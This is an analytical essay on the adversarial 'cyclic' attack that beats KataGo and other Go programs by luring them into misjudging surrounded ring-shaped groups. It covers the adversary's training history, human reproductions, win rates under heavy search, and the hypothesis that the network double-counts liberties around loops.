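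Early in training, the adversary often beat cp39, but Pelrine found no consistent plan in its play. The captures usually came very soon after KataGo's mistake. He concluded that KataGo's early networks, without search, misjudge liberties in many kinds of position.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary had a clear method, though most of the groups it captured were not yet rings. It led KataGo to build a huge group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with kos and with single stones in atari that KataGo could have captured at any time. Often the decisive mistake was a move that looked sensible. With two liberties left, KataGo filled one of them to keep two parts of its group connected, and the adversary captured everything on the next move. In one of these games, KataGo should have given up a few stones at the bottom of the board to secure the main group, but it tried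 to keep them all and lost its entire right side.

This method worked against cp127 and Latest without search. It almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits, since KataGo could still save the group until just before the capture and even a short look-ahead would show the danger. It also worked less well against cp39, the weakest victim. Pelrine attributes this to the many routine defensive moves that cp39 made when it was far ahead, including captures of the stones left in atari. Some of these moves happened to save the big group. Human beginners do much the same because they can't tell which defences are necessary. If this is right, the attack depends partly on the victim playing efficiently, as Latest had learned to do by not wasting moves on groups that it rated as safe.

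From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. For a long time it still struggled against search, and Pelrine thinks its traps closed too soon after KataGo's last chance to escape. Successful attacks on KataGo with 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the two. Many of the adversary's rings allowed fewer, often because it still left kos and stones in atari around them, which had helped with the earlier method but did not always help here. It did not regularly build rings whose fate was settled further ahead until near the end of training, at nearly 500 million steps. It then began to beat strong search consistently.

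Given this history, the ring was probably related to the earlier attacks rather than a lucky find. The two later methods both target a large group whose safety KataGo misjudges, and the ring seems to have prevailed because KataGo still misjudges the group when it looks several moves ahead. The evidence is one person's reading of at most a few hundred games from a single training run, so another run might have developed differently.

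### How the adversary loses

Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, but failed to finish the attack. KataGo's network probably evaluates the two shapes in much the same way.

In four of the ten, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and KataGo saved the group. Some of these mistakes came from the adversary's look-ahead, which models KataGo without search and so predicted no defence, making the capture seem less urgent than it was. Wang and colleagues suggest two other possible causes: the adversary may sometimes misjudge rings itself, and it is not very good at Go.

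In the other six games, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture the ring. KataGo broke the wall, either by capturing some of the wall's stones or by connecting the ring to another of its own groups. These moves may have been responses to the danger, but most were also ordinary ways of tidying up a won game, so KataGo may have rescued the ring by accident, as cp39 did. A KataGo win is therefore weak evidence that KataGo evaluated the ring correctly.

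The adversary plays poorly against an opponent without this blind spot. Tony Wang, a novice player on the team, beat its final version by 65.5 points as White and by 36.5 as Black, according to the team's page *Human games*.

When Wang and colleagues tested the adversary on smaller boards against Latest with 8,192 visits, it built rings and won only on boards of 12×12 or larger. A small board has little room for an inside group, a ring and a wall, let alone territory elsewhere. The adversary had also practised less on small boards, with only 11% of its training games played on sizes below 12×12. The cut-off therefore shows where this adversary can carry out the attack, but networks may begin to misjudge rings at a different size. Tseng and colleagues found such errors on 11×11 boards in a Go program with a different kind of network.

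### The same attack by hand

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. In one of his published games, he played against a KataGo network that Wu had trained for a tournament. The network was probably at least as strong as Latest, and it played Black with 100,000 visits per move.

By move 36, Pelrine has an inside group in place towards the upper right. By move 95, he has arranged the surrounding stones so that the best move for KataGo, playing Black, is to fill the last gap in the loop. Normal good play therefore completes the ring. By move 122, Pelrine has surrounded the ring. He then has to fill its liberties before KataGo defends it, and KataGo has dozens of turns to do that. KataGo resigns at move 210, when it can no longer save any of its stones in the upper right.

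The wall does not have to be solid. In another game, Pelrine gave a KataGo-based bot nine handicap stones, so his inside group was surrounded from the start. His wall had so many defects that the bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured key stones, but it did neither. Less expert players have also used the method. One OGS user reported beating a KataGo bot that searched 50 playouts per move.

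The attack became harder after Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training. Early in 2023, Wu wrote in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the newest network had improved mainly in positions close to the capture. An attacker who made the outcome inevitable further in advance could probably still win.

In May 2024, Pelrine beat a retrained network with 512 visits, after more than 20 failed attempts. In many of these he had built and surrounded the ring, but KataGo responded to the danger in time. In the game he won, Pelrine, playing Black, disguised the last threat to the ring as a threat to its tail, a string of white stones that he could cut off. At move 277 he threatened the tail with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. Connecting the tail would have lost everything, and KataGo avoided that by playing elsewhere. Pelrine took the tail, a large gain, but KataGo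 would still have been well ahead if the ring had survived. It could have saved the ring by capturing part of the inside group, but at move 280 it played elsewhere again. Pelrine filled another liberty, and the ring was lost.

Pelrine hypothesizes that the last threat before the ring becomes impossible to save should not look like a threat to it. Taking the tail was worth so much that Black would have wanted to do it anyway.

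Two months later, after only two failed attempts, Pelrine beat the same network when it searched with 4,096 visits, eight times as many as in the May game. This time he copied the adversary that builds very large rings, aiming for a big ring with one eye and plenty of liberties for the groups surrounding it. At move 142, KataGo seemed to detect the threat and made the eye, although it could have run away or taken points elsewhere. At move 232, it could still have forced a seki with one of Pelrine's surrounding groups, which would have given it time to capture another. It didn't, and it lost the ring at move 253.

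## How often the attack wins, and what search changes

Wang and colleagues measured how reliably the attack works by playing the final version of the cyclic adversary against Latest in matches of 50 to about 1,000 games. The adversary always had 600 visits per move, while Latest had from one visit to ten million.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
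| Latest with the pass-alive defence | 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) | 99.6–100% |
| Latest with the pass-alive defence | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) | 94–97% |
| Latest | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) | 96–98% |
| Latest | 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) | 69–91% |
| Latest | 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) | 58–84% |

The last two matches were short because so much search is slow. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. When ELF OpenGo beat four top professionals, it used 80,000 search steps per move, 125 times fewer than ten million.

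Fifty games per match are too few to show that ten million visits protect KataGo better than one million. The ten-million-visit search also used 1,024 parallel threads, while the one-million-visit search used ten, and for a given number of visits more threads tend to make KataGo weaker. An appendix to the same paper gives the adversary's win rate at ten million visits as 76.7%, well within the margin of error. The fall from about 97% at 4,096 visits is too large to be chance. But some of the adversary's losses came from its own mistakes, including five of its nine losses at one million visits.

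### Beating KataGo, losing to novices

Tony Wang, the novice on the team, won both of his published games against the adversary, even though its results against Latest imply an Elo rating far above any human's. The adversary won 97.3% of its games, or about 36 for every loss, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 620 points. Latest's estimated rating is about 4500 with 512 playouts, so the adversary's would be above 5100. At that rating, it would lose to the best human, rated 3845, less than once in a thousand games.

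The public also did well against the attacking program, so it ranked only about 17 kyu after a month on the Go server KGS. JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot on the same server, ranked 9 dan, 25 grades higher.

A stronger Go player makes better moves against everyone, so an advantage over one opponent usually carries over to others. The adversary's advantage, however, depends on its opponent leaving a large ring undefended. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that circular results become rarer as players improve in real games such as Go, and Wang and colleagues contrast their own result with that argument. KataGo is far above human level, but it still belongs to a circle in which it loses to the adversary, the adversary loses to a novice, and the novice loses to KataGo.

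These human games were not quite a fair test of the adversary. Its look-ahead modeled every human opponent as Latest without search, so it predicted that people would make KataGo's mistakes. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, because the adversary often fails even against other KataGo checkpoints. They are probably right, since better predictions might have helped it avoid some failed traps but would not have given it another way to win.

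### Did computing power win the games?

In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter disputed that weak players had beaten KataGo. The commenter argued that a KataGo-style training program had found the winning strategy, using 7 to 14% of KataGo's own training compute, and that humans merely carried it out. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody says the computer won the game. The commenter then asked whether a person would really have beaten the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by using the findings of an engine that could query a simulation of him millions of times. The author answered that nobody can memorise millions of positions, so the engine would have to supply something short enough to learn and apply, which is what players call a strategy.

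The objection is right about discovery. Professionals and enthusiasts had studied with KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. But training compute normally makes a program better at Go in general, and here it didn't. Wu's original KataGo run used 513 V100 GPU-days and produced a network that beat ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The cyclic adversary took more than four times as much and ended up at 17 kyu. (The comparison is rough, since much of the adversary's compute went on running its victims' searches.)

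Computing power during the game doesn't explain the wins either. At ten million visits per move, KataGo searched more than 16,000 times as much as the adversary. Against Latest with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more may have made it slightly worse.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other Go programs that learned through self-play. It won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF 80,000. Both usually beat Latest when Latest uses 128 visits, which is roughly where it becomes superhuman.

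These rates are far below the adversary's results against KataGo, but they are still remarkable for a player of its standard, since even top professionals almost never beat programs this strong. The adversary was also at a disadvantage in these games because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies. Fitting the other programs into the search would have taken a lot of engineering. One of the researchers said in the online discussion that it was unclear whether better predictions would have helped.

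The low rates could mean that the other programs judge cyclic groups better, or only that this adversary has more trouble luring them into building such groups. When Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo (another independent reproduction of AlphaZero) by hand, all three misjudged cyclic groups badly, as KataGo did. This suggests that the other programs are no better at judging them. Wu accepts that a program's style may make cyclic groups easier or harder to set up, but thinks the main difference is that the adversary trained against KataGo and not the others. Wu thinks an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would probably win consistently. The commenter who had called the weakness specific to one program withdrew the claim.

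Go programs had shared weaknesses before the cyclic attack. A common one involved ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the result depends on stones far away. KataGo's developers addressed this by adding a hand-written ladder calculation to the network's input. Another weakness involved the Flying Dagger, a family of very complicated openings in which one unusual move can be essential. The developers added many of its variations to the training data. According to the researchers, the cyclic attack was the first to beat top programs consistently without repeating specific sequences of moves, even when the programs used substantial search.

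### Wins by human players

People can adapt the attack to a new opponent, but the adversary could not. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits (*Human games*). His result isn't directly comparable to the adversary's 6.1% win rate because the visit counts differ, but it supports Wu's view that Leela Zero has much the same weakness.

Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 visits per move. In the Leela Zero game, he had an inside group ready by move 61. At move 96 he passed up a safe connection to surround the ring, and by move 156 he had surrounded it. Leela Zero could still have saved itself by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't, and it resigned after losing the ring at move 199. These were single published games, so they show that the attack can work at 100,000 visits but not how often a human would win.

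The best evidence of how often the attack wins comes from the KGS server, where Pelrine played JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available there, under the server's normal conditions. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also won games in which the bot had three, five and nine handicap stones, although a top human given nine stones would beat practically anyone, human or machine.

Other players have reproduced the method. Wang and colleagues list independent human wins over KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. A Bilibili user also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone handicap. The attack therefore doesn't depend on one player or one set of weights. However, Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur, and the attacker needs enough skill to keep the inside group and the wall alive until the capture.

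### Two reports from 2026

In August 2026, Ke Jie, the Chinese professional who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that humans could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. He said researchers had used very weak programs to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do the same, even when giving the program nine stones. This account comes from a Chinese media post, 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

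Ke was probably talking about the cyclic attack, since the weak program, the human imitators and the nine stones all match its history. But the account doesn't mention rings or surrounded groups, and it describes the method poorly. In it, a human plays messy moves while the program follows along and gradually wears itself out, whereas in the games analysed so far, KataGo loses mainly because it doesn't respond to moves around the ring. Ke also said that knowing about the bug in 2017 would have guaranteed a win over AlphaGo. Nobody has tested this, although Wu's results with AlphaZero-style programs make it plausible that AlphaGo misjudged rings too.

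A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, had beaten KataGo 2–1. Shin received two handicap stones in every game, which PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) that KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds per move.

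Shin lost the first game on 17 July. After a small mistake at move 90, Shin's only good option was to try to kill a white group in the centre, and the attempt failed. The newspaper remarks that saving a weak group is what AI does best. Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points in 290 moves. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, called it the first win by a professional over KataGo in an official game, while noting the two-stone handicap. Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points in 221 moves, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

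Shin's match doesn't belong among the human wins by cyclic attack, because accounts of it show no sign of one. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes his plan for the last game, which was to avoid fighting and hold secure territory. The two stones put him about 18.5 points ahead at the start, and he needed to keep enough of that lead. He won with ordinary strong Go, which was impressive because KataGo had previously dominated professionals at the same handicap. Pelrine, a far weaker player, used the cyclic attack to win without a handicap.

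### What more search repairs

The adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more, but this alone does not prove that search helps KataGo judge rings. The adversary looks ahead as if the victim did not search, so its predictions get worse as the real victim searches more. When an older version of the adversary used A-MCTS-R, which simulates the victim's search, it won all its games at the visit counts tested. Heavy search may also make KataGo less likely to build rings. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who dislikes mushrooms, who will rarely eat a poisonous one even if they are bad at identifying them.

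Wang and colleagues tested KataGo's judgement more directly with fixed positions. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last point in each where it could still have won. He favoured positions with a clear difference between winning and losing moves. The team then gave KataGo more visits and recorded which move it ranked first. Inconclusive moves were typically threats that the opponent had to answer, after which KataGo would face the same problem again.

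A second set contained six positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's mistake.

| Visits | First set: winning move | First set: inconclusive | First set: losing move | Three-move traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 of 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

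Search helps in these positions. With 500,000 visits, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible, KataGo finds a winning move in eight of the first ten positions and in five of the six three-move traps. It finds the answer to the sixth trap between one million and 2.5 million visits. More visits do not always improve its choice. In one position, KataGo ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000.

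The ten games came from an older adversary, saved after 498 million training steps, that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary creates positions that are harder for KataGo. Wang and colleagues randomly chose five games that it had won against KataGo with a million visits, went back to the last position in each where KataGo could still have won, and gave KataGo a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

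Five positions are too few to estimate how often KataGo would fail with a billion visits, and it had already misplayed all five with a million. They do show that KataGo can still make the mistake with a thousand times more search. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. Wang and colleagues conclude that search is a useful partial defence, but is unlikely to remove the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware.

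### Traps that close later

The final adversary's traps are harder for KataGo partly because they take more moves to complete. Wang and colleagues measured this with moves-to-capture, the number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of its group. They counted moves to the fastest available capture because, in the actual game, KataGo might resign early or the adversary might delay once the group could not be saved. They added any delaying moves KataGo played, since it may have evaluated those moves as useful and searched them.

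In 25 sampled wins by the older adversary against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the trap took an average of 6.36 moves, with a standard deviation of 2.87. In 25 sampled wins by the final adversary against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.36 moves, with a standard deviation of 2.69. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.014). Six traps in the first sample took three moves, while none in the second took fewer than five. One game originally sampled was replaced because it contained an unusually complicated ko.

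One explanation is that the adversary learned to set longer traps by training against deeper search. Another is selection. KataGo with ten million visits escapes the short traps, which leaves mostly long ones among the adversary's wins. Selection may matter more than Wang and colleagues think, who discount it because the adversary still wins about three-quarters of these games. If trap lengths in the first group followed a bell curve, removing the shortest quarter would raise the mean by about 1.2 moves, more than half of the observed difference. This is an extreme case, since many of the adversary's losses have other causes. Both effects probably contribute, and the training history supports the first explanation, because the adversary began to beat strong search only when it learned to set longer traps.

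An extra two moves make the trap harder to detect, even for a program that examines millions of positions, because KataGo's network misjudges every position along the way. In an ordinary fight, KataGo doesn't have to search all the way to a capture. Its value head detects a doomed group several moves earlier, so the search only has to reach a position where that happens. With a ring, the value head may keep rating KataGo's position as won until just before the capture, so the search has to go almost to the end of the trap.

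The search also has little reason to go there. With the *V(c)* terms nearly equal, as they tend to be when KataGo is far ahead, it roughly takes whichever move has the highest

$$\frac{P(c)}{1+N(c)}.$$

This divides the visits among the moves roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. Suppose the attacker needs *k* particular moves to complete the capture, and KataGo's policy head gives each of them probability *p*. Even ignoring KataGo's replies in between, only a fraction *p<sup>k</sup>* of the walks down the tree will follow the whole sequence. The search should therefore first reach the capture after about

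$$N \approx \frac{1}{p^k}$$

visits. If *p* is 5%, three attacking moves take about 8,000 visits, four take 160,000 and five take 3.2 million. The 5% is only an illustration, but for any fixed *p* each further attacking move multiplies the cost by 1/*p*. Two extra moves on the board, one by each player, can thus cancel out a twentyfold increase in search.

Length is not the only factor. A three-move trap contains only two attacking moves, yet KataGo failed in one of the six positions even with a million visits. In this simple model, that would require the policy head to give each of those moves a probability of about 0.1%. Probabilities that low are conceivable if the policy head treats the ring as safe and attacks on it as pointless.

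Reaching the capture once in the search is not enough to change KataGo's choice of move. If 99 walks through a move returned a 0.99 chance of winning and one ended in the capture with a value of zero, the average would still be 0.98. The search will then choose the capture more often on the attacker's turn, and the values just above it will fall. But further up the tree, where KataGo is to move, the search can switch to an unrefuted reply that the value head still rates at 0.99. It may have to refute many such replies separately before the one move that saves the ring stands out. KataGo can also insert threats that the attacker must answer, each of which pushes the capture two moves further away.

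After about a million training games, the adversary's value head can often detect that a ring is in danger without searching ahead to the capture, and 600 visits are usually enough to finish the attack.

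## The explanation that liberties are counted more than once

The adversary learned to judge many rings correctly with a network far smaller than KataGo's, so a neural network can learn to do this. The leading explanation for KataGo's errors comes from its creator, David Wu, who thinks its network learned a way of counting liberties that works on almost every group but fails when a group forms a large loop.

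Wu gave an early version of this explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, calling it a slight oversimplification. In this account, the network behaves as if it started at one stone and followed the group in every direction, adding up liberties or eyes until the group ended. If it counts two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, it rates the group as safe. But a ring has no end, so the count continues around it and adds the same liberties again on every lap. Wang and colleagues similarly say that the network cannot detect when the count has returned to a point it already covered.

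### Counts passed from stone to stone

A 3×3 convolution carries information only one point further, so the network needs many layers to count the liberties of a large group. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu described how it might do this by passing partial counts along the stones at each layer, with a separate count for each direction. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of 3 from its eastern neighbour and 1 from its western neighbour. It passes 3 + 1 = 4 to the west and 1 + 1 = 2 to the east. The stone's own total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

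Convolutions could plausibly learn this, since they compute weighted sums over neighbouring points, and a threshold step can erase the count wherever the chain of stones stops. In symbols, the count that stone *i* passes to its neighbour *j* is

$$m_{i\to j}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

Here *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the number of liberties next to stone *i*, and the sum runs over its neighbours in the group except *j*. Leaving out *j* prevents a count from going straight back to the stone it came from. In a group that branches like a tree, only one route connects any two stones, so each liberty reaches each stone once and the totals are right. In a ring, two routes connect any two stones, and a count can also go round the ring repeatedly.

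A toy example shows how large the error can get. It is only an illustration, not a circuit that anyone has measured in KataGo. Take a chain of 24 stones in which every fourth stone has one liberty of its own and the others have none, so the group has six liberties. After *t* steps, the count arriving at stone *i* from one side is the sum over the previous *t* stones:

$$A_i(t)=\ell_{i-1}+\ell_{i-2}+\dots+\ell_{i-t}$$

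The count from the other side, *B<sub>i</sub>(t)*, is the same sum in the opposite direction, and the stone's estimate for the whole group is *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* + *A<sub>i</sub>(t)* + *B<sub>i</sub>(t)*. If the chain is a line, the sums run out of stones at the two ends. If the ends join, the sums never run out. For a stone near the middle with no liberty of its own, the estimates are:

| Steps | Estimate in a line | Estimate in a ring |
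|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 24 | 6 | 12 |
| 36 | 6 | 18 |

After 36 steps in the ring, the count from each side covers one and a half laps and comes to 9. The two counts add up to an estimate of 18 liberties for the stone, three times the true number.

KataGo has enough layers for 36 steps. In the design Wu published in 2019, an ordinary block contains two 3×3 convolutions, so 36 steps would take 18 blocks, and Latest has 40. If every convolution in those 40 blocks passed counts along, the estimate would reach 40.

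Stopping the count early would not solve the problem, because no fixed number of steps works for both shapes. At 12 steps, the estimate for the ring happens to be right, but the count for a stone at the end of the line includes only three of the six liberties, because the furthest is 23 steps away.

The toy rule also leaves out the fact that one empty point can touch two stones of the same group. In the L-shaped group described earlier, the three stones touch three, two and three empty points, which add up to eight. The group has only seven liberties, because the point in the crook of the L touches two stones. Simple addition is therefore slightly wrong even without a loop, and a working network needs some local correction for shared points. If KataGo counts roughly as Wu suggests, its actual rule must be more elaborate than this one.

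Even so, a threefold overcount would explain much of KataGo's behaviour. In the earlier capturing race, KataGo had lost the race once the ring was down to four liberties against the inside group's five. If it counted each of the ring's liberties three times, it would count 12 at that point and six when two were left, both more than five. The count would fall below five only when the ring had one liberty left, which KataGo would count as three. With these numbers, KataGo would rate the race as won until the ring was in atari, one move before its capture, which is when its estimate often collapses in real games. A different multiple or a different inside group would change when the estimate collapsed, so the match is only suggestive.

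### The same fault in belief propagation

Belief propagation, a well-studied algorithm, has the same flaw. It calculates probabilities in a network whose nodes are uncertain facts, where a link means that one fact bears directly on another. Each node sends evidence to its neighbours in messages and combines the messages it receives into a probability. The rules in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (2013) exclude from each message any evidence that came from the node receiving it, just as the liberty rule above excludes *j*.

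According to *Counting Belief Propagation* (2012), belief propagation gives exact results when the network contains no cycles, but with cycles it may not settle on an answer, or may settle on a wrong one. *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) explains that messages travel around a cycle and return to the node they started from, so the algorithm counts the same information several times. Leaving out the recipient's own message when computing the message to send it prevents this only for loops of length two, in which a message goes to a neighbour and straight back.

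Suppose a single clue makes something twice as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 67%. If the clue goes around a loop and the algorithm counts it three times, as if it were three independent clues, the odds become eight to one, which is a probability of 89%.

That answer is overconfident, but it still favors the correct conclusion. *Counting Belief Propagation* notes that belief propagation often gives correct results in practice despite cycles. Counting a ring's liberties three times would likewise do no harm if the ring is safe anyway. It matters only when it makes a dead group look alive, and an attacker can search for those cases.

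The comparison with belief propagation makes Wu's explanation more credible, since it shows that passing local summaries between neighbours can work perfectly on trees and fail on loops, but it does not show that KataGo does anything similar. People designed belief propagation and can read its rules. It also repeats the same rule at every step, whereas each of KataGo's layers has its own weights, so a later layer could in principle undo an earlier layer's overcount.

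### Why training would settle on a faulty rule

Training was unlikely to correct the error if it hardly ever affected the result of a game. Wu guesses that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, which would be at most about 57,000 of the 56.6 million games that Latest trained on. That is still a lot of games, but the network was learning everything else about Go from the other 99.9%.

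Even those figures may overstate the pressure to learn. Wu pointed out in the *Ars Technica* thread that rings which the faulty rule miscounts are often alive anyway, partly because a loop can turn false eyes into real ones. If the network rates a living ring as safe for the wrong reason, its prediction is still correct, so training doesn't correct the rule. The network gets an error to learn from only when a ring it rated as safe dies. In self-play, the opponent is the same network and makes the same misjudgement, so it is unlikely to attack such a ring.

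A correct rule would also be harder to learn. The network would have to record where each counted liberty came from, or which part of the loop it had already counted. A full record would need a separate marker for each of the board's 361 points, and Latest has only 256 channels for everything it computes. The network could use fewer channels by, for example, picking one stone of the ring, treating the loop as cut there, and counting the rest as a line. But it would first have to detect the loop and then use the same cut for every stone, which takes more layers. Training improves each layer in small steps, and the first steps towards such a method might bring no benefit.

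Small loops need a different explanation. Under the toy rule, the overcount is roughly twice the number of steps divided by the number of stones, so it is largest for the shortest loops. With eight stones around a single eye, the rule would count each liberty about nine times after 36 steps. Yet KataGo judges small eyes very well. Wu notes that such shapes are common and fit within a few layers, and argues that the network has to recognise them anyway to tell whether a group has two eyes. This is plausible, but it means that KataGo must have learned exceptions to the simple rule for small loops, and the hypothesis requires that those exceptions do not extend to large ones.

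Wu found further support for the rarity argument early in 2023, after KataGo's training had begun to include games that started from ring positions. These were only a few tenths of a per cent of games, yet the network's predictions for many rings changed dramatically within two months. Wu inferred that such positions must have been much rarer before, or the network would have learned from them already. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because Wu chose the added positions by hand, and according to Wang and colleagues many were contrasting pairs in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or eyes. The network would learn far less from a natural ring that would have lived anyway, so natural rings may have been uninformative and less rare than Wu inferred.

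### What KataGo receives about liberties

KataGo does not have to count all liberties itself, so the hypothesis must explain how the network could miscount something it receives as input. Wang and colleagues describe miscounted liberties on very large groups as an older weakness of Go programs, and say that KataGo reduces it by feeding liberty counts into the network.

Part of the answer is that the inputs give liberty counts only up to three. In the 2019 design, three yes-or-no maps of the board mark the stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties. A group with four liberties and a group with 18 look the same in these maps, so the network has to count those liberties itself. In the capturing race above, KataGo has already lost when the ring gets down to four liberties, before any of the three maps marks it. A miscount at higher numbers could therefore be enough to lose the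 race even if the inputs were accurate.

The inputs also describe only the current board. To judge a race, the network has to estimate how many moves each side will need, which can differ from the number of liberties. If an attacker must connect a nearby stone before safely filling a liberty, that liberty takes two moves instead of one, so a group with two liberties may take three moves to capture. The network has to work this out and combine the information along the group. It could go around a ring more than once while doing this, even if its inputs included every ordinary liberty count.

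Counting liberties more than once does not explain why KataGo's estimate often stays high until one move before the capture. By then the ring has usually passed through three liberties and two, and at each stage the inputs marked each of its stones as having that many liberties. If KataGo's only mistake were counting six liberties as 18, these marks should have corrected it several moves earlier. Something else must make a ring with two liberties look safe, or the network must give the marks too little weight.

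Before the adversary began using rings, it won by capturing huge groups with very few liberties. Most of those groups were not rings, and KataGo's inputs marked how few liberties they had. So without search, KataGo can mishandle a large group that is short of liberties even when the inputs give the correct number and there is no loop to count around. Wu's hypothesis does not cover those errors. Unlike the ring errors, they were nearly always corrected by a modest amount of search.

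It is also unclear how much the liberty inputs contribute. When Wu removed all the Go-specific inputs, along with two small rules about passing, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. The network evidently makes some use of these inputs, but they also include ladders and pass-alive areas, and Wu did not test the liberty maps separately.

Global pooling is another way to avoid passing information from neighbour to neighbour. An average over the board could give the total number of liberties of all Black's groups. But Black has many groups in a real position, and the average does not separate the ring's liberties from those of a safe group in the corner. The network would have to put each group in its own channel before pooling, which would itself be difficult.

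Pooling could make the misjudgement harder to correct. KataGo's value head computes the chance of winning from averages over the whole board. If the earlier layers have wrongly marked all 50 stones of a ring as safe, the average includes the same error 50 times, and the value head has no separate count that could correct it.

### Liberties or eyes

Wu's forum version of the hypothesis mentions "eyes and/or liberties", and the eye version fits the last moves of the attack better. Two eyes make a group permanently safe even if they are its only liberties, so a safe group can keep the two-liberty mark for the rest of the game. If KataGo's network wrongly treats a ring as having two eyes, the mark gives it no reason to treat the ring as in danger.

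Less double counting is needed to cause a serious error with eyes than with liberties. Suppose the 24-stone ring has one real eye, ten stones away from a given stone in one direction and 14 in the other. Information about the eye reaches that stone from one side after ten steps and from the other after 14. If the network adds the two signals together, it counts two eyes, and the group seems permanently alive. In a line of stones, the information could arrive from only one side. Counting one eye as two changes the result, while counting six liberties as 12 matters only if a neighbouring group has a number in between.

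But this rule can't explain the error when the ring has no eye to count twice. In that case the network might be counting the space around the inside group as an eye, because it predicts that the stones there will be captured. That space touches the ring on many sides, so signals about it could arrive from several directions. This explanation is speculative, and it also assumes that the network judges the inside group to be dead, which the attack is designed to encourage.

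Nothing so far rules out that KataGo miscounts both liberties and eyes. Wu varied the number of liberties in some of the contrasting training positions and the number of eyes that look false but are real in others, evidently thinking the network might need to learn about either.

Those false-looking eyes show that a local rule can also count too few eyes. Landman's mathematical treatment of eyes in Go gives the traditional test for a real eye: the owner must hold all the points next to it and enough of the diagonal ones, which means one in a corner, two on an edge and three in the middle of the board. Because this test looks only at the immediate surroundings, it can wrongly reject both eyes of a two-headed dragon, the kind of living ring described earlier. Landman calls such situations "extremely rare, but not unknown" in actual play and cites one from a professional game. A network that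 relied on this test would make the opposite error from one that passed eye counts around the loop and so counted too many.

KataGo's errors do not all seem to favour its own side. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one participant described KataGo starting a complicated ko fight, or playing elsewhere, when it could simply have killed the adversary's large ring-shaped group. Another replied that errors about rings, like those about ladders, can turn a win into a loss or the reverse, because the network has not learned the underlying concept.

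Overcounting can account for that example. It makes every ring look safer than it is, whoever owns it. If the ring is KataGo's, a lost position looks won. If it is the opponent's, KataGo may not try to kill it, or may think that killing it needs a ko. A ring that KataGo rated as weaker than it was would be evidence against overcounting, but the thread contains no clear example. If such cases were common, it would be more accurate to say that KataGo judges rings badly in general and that double counting is one of several errors.

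### The objection about interior liberties

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* expresses doubt that the counting theory fully explains the failure, but offers no more precise theory. KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has interior liberties, meaning empty points that it surrounds, so it is unclear why the network would mishandle such liberties in a cyclic group.

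Wu replied that this observation supports the theory, because KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large loop and fails consistently when there is one, so the loop must be the cause. Wu had also edited positions to break the loop while keeping the inside group surrounded, and reported that the misjudgement disappeared. This happened both when most of the ring's liberties were outside it and when most were shared with the inside group.

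The reply answers the objection by showing that interior liberties are not the cause, but it does not establish that the network counts anything twice. Other faults would also appear only when there is a loop. For instance, the network might never have learned to recognize a surrounded ring, and might instead rely on the pattern that large groups with many connected stones usually live.

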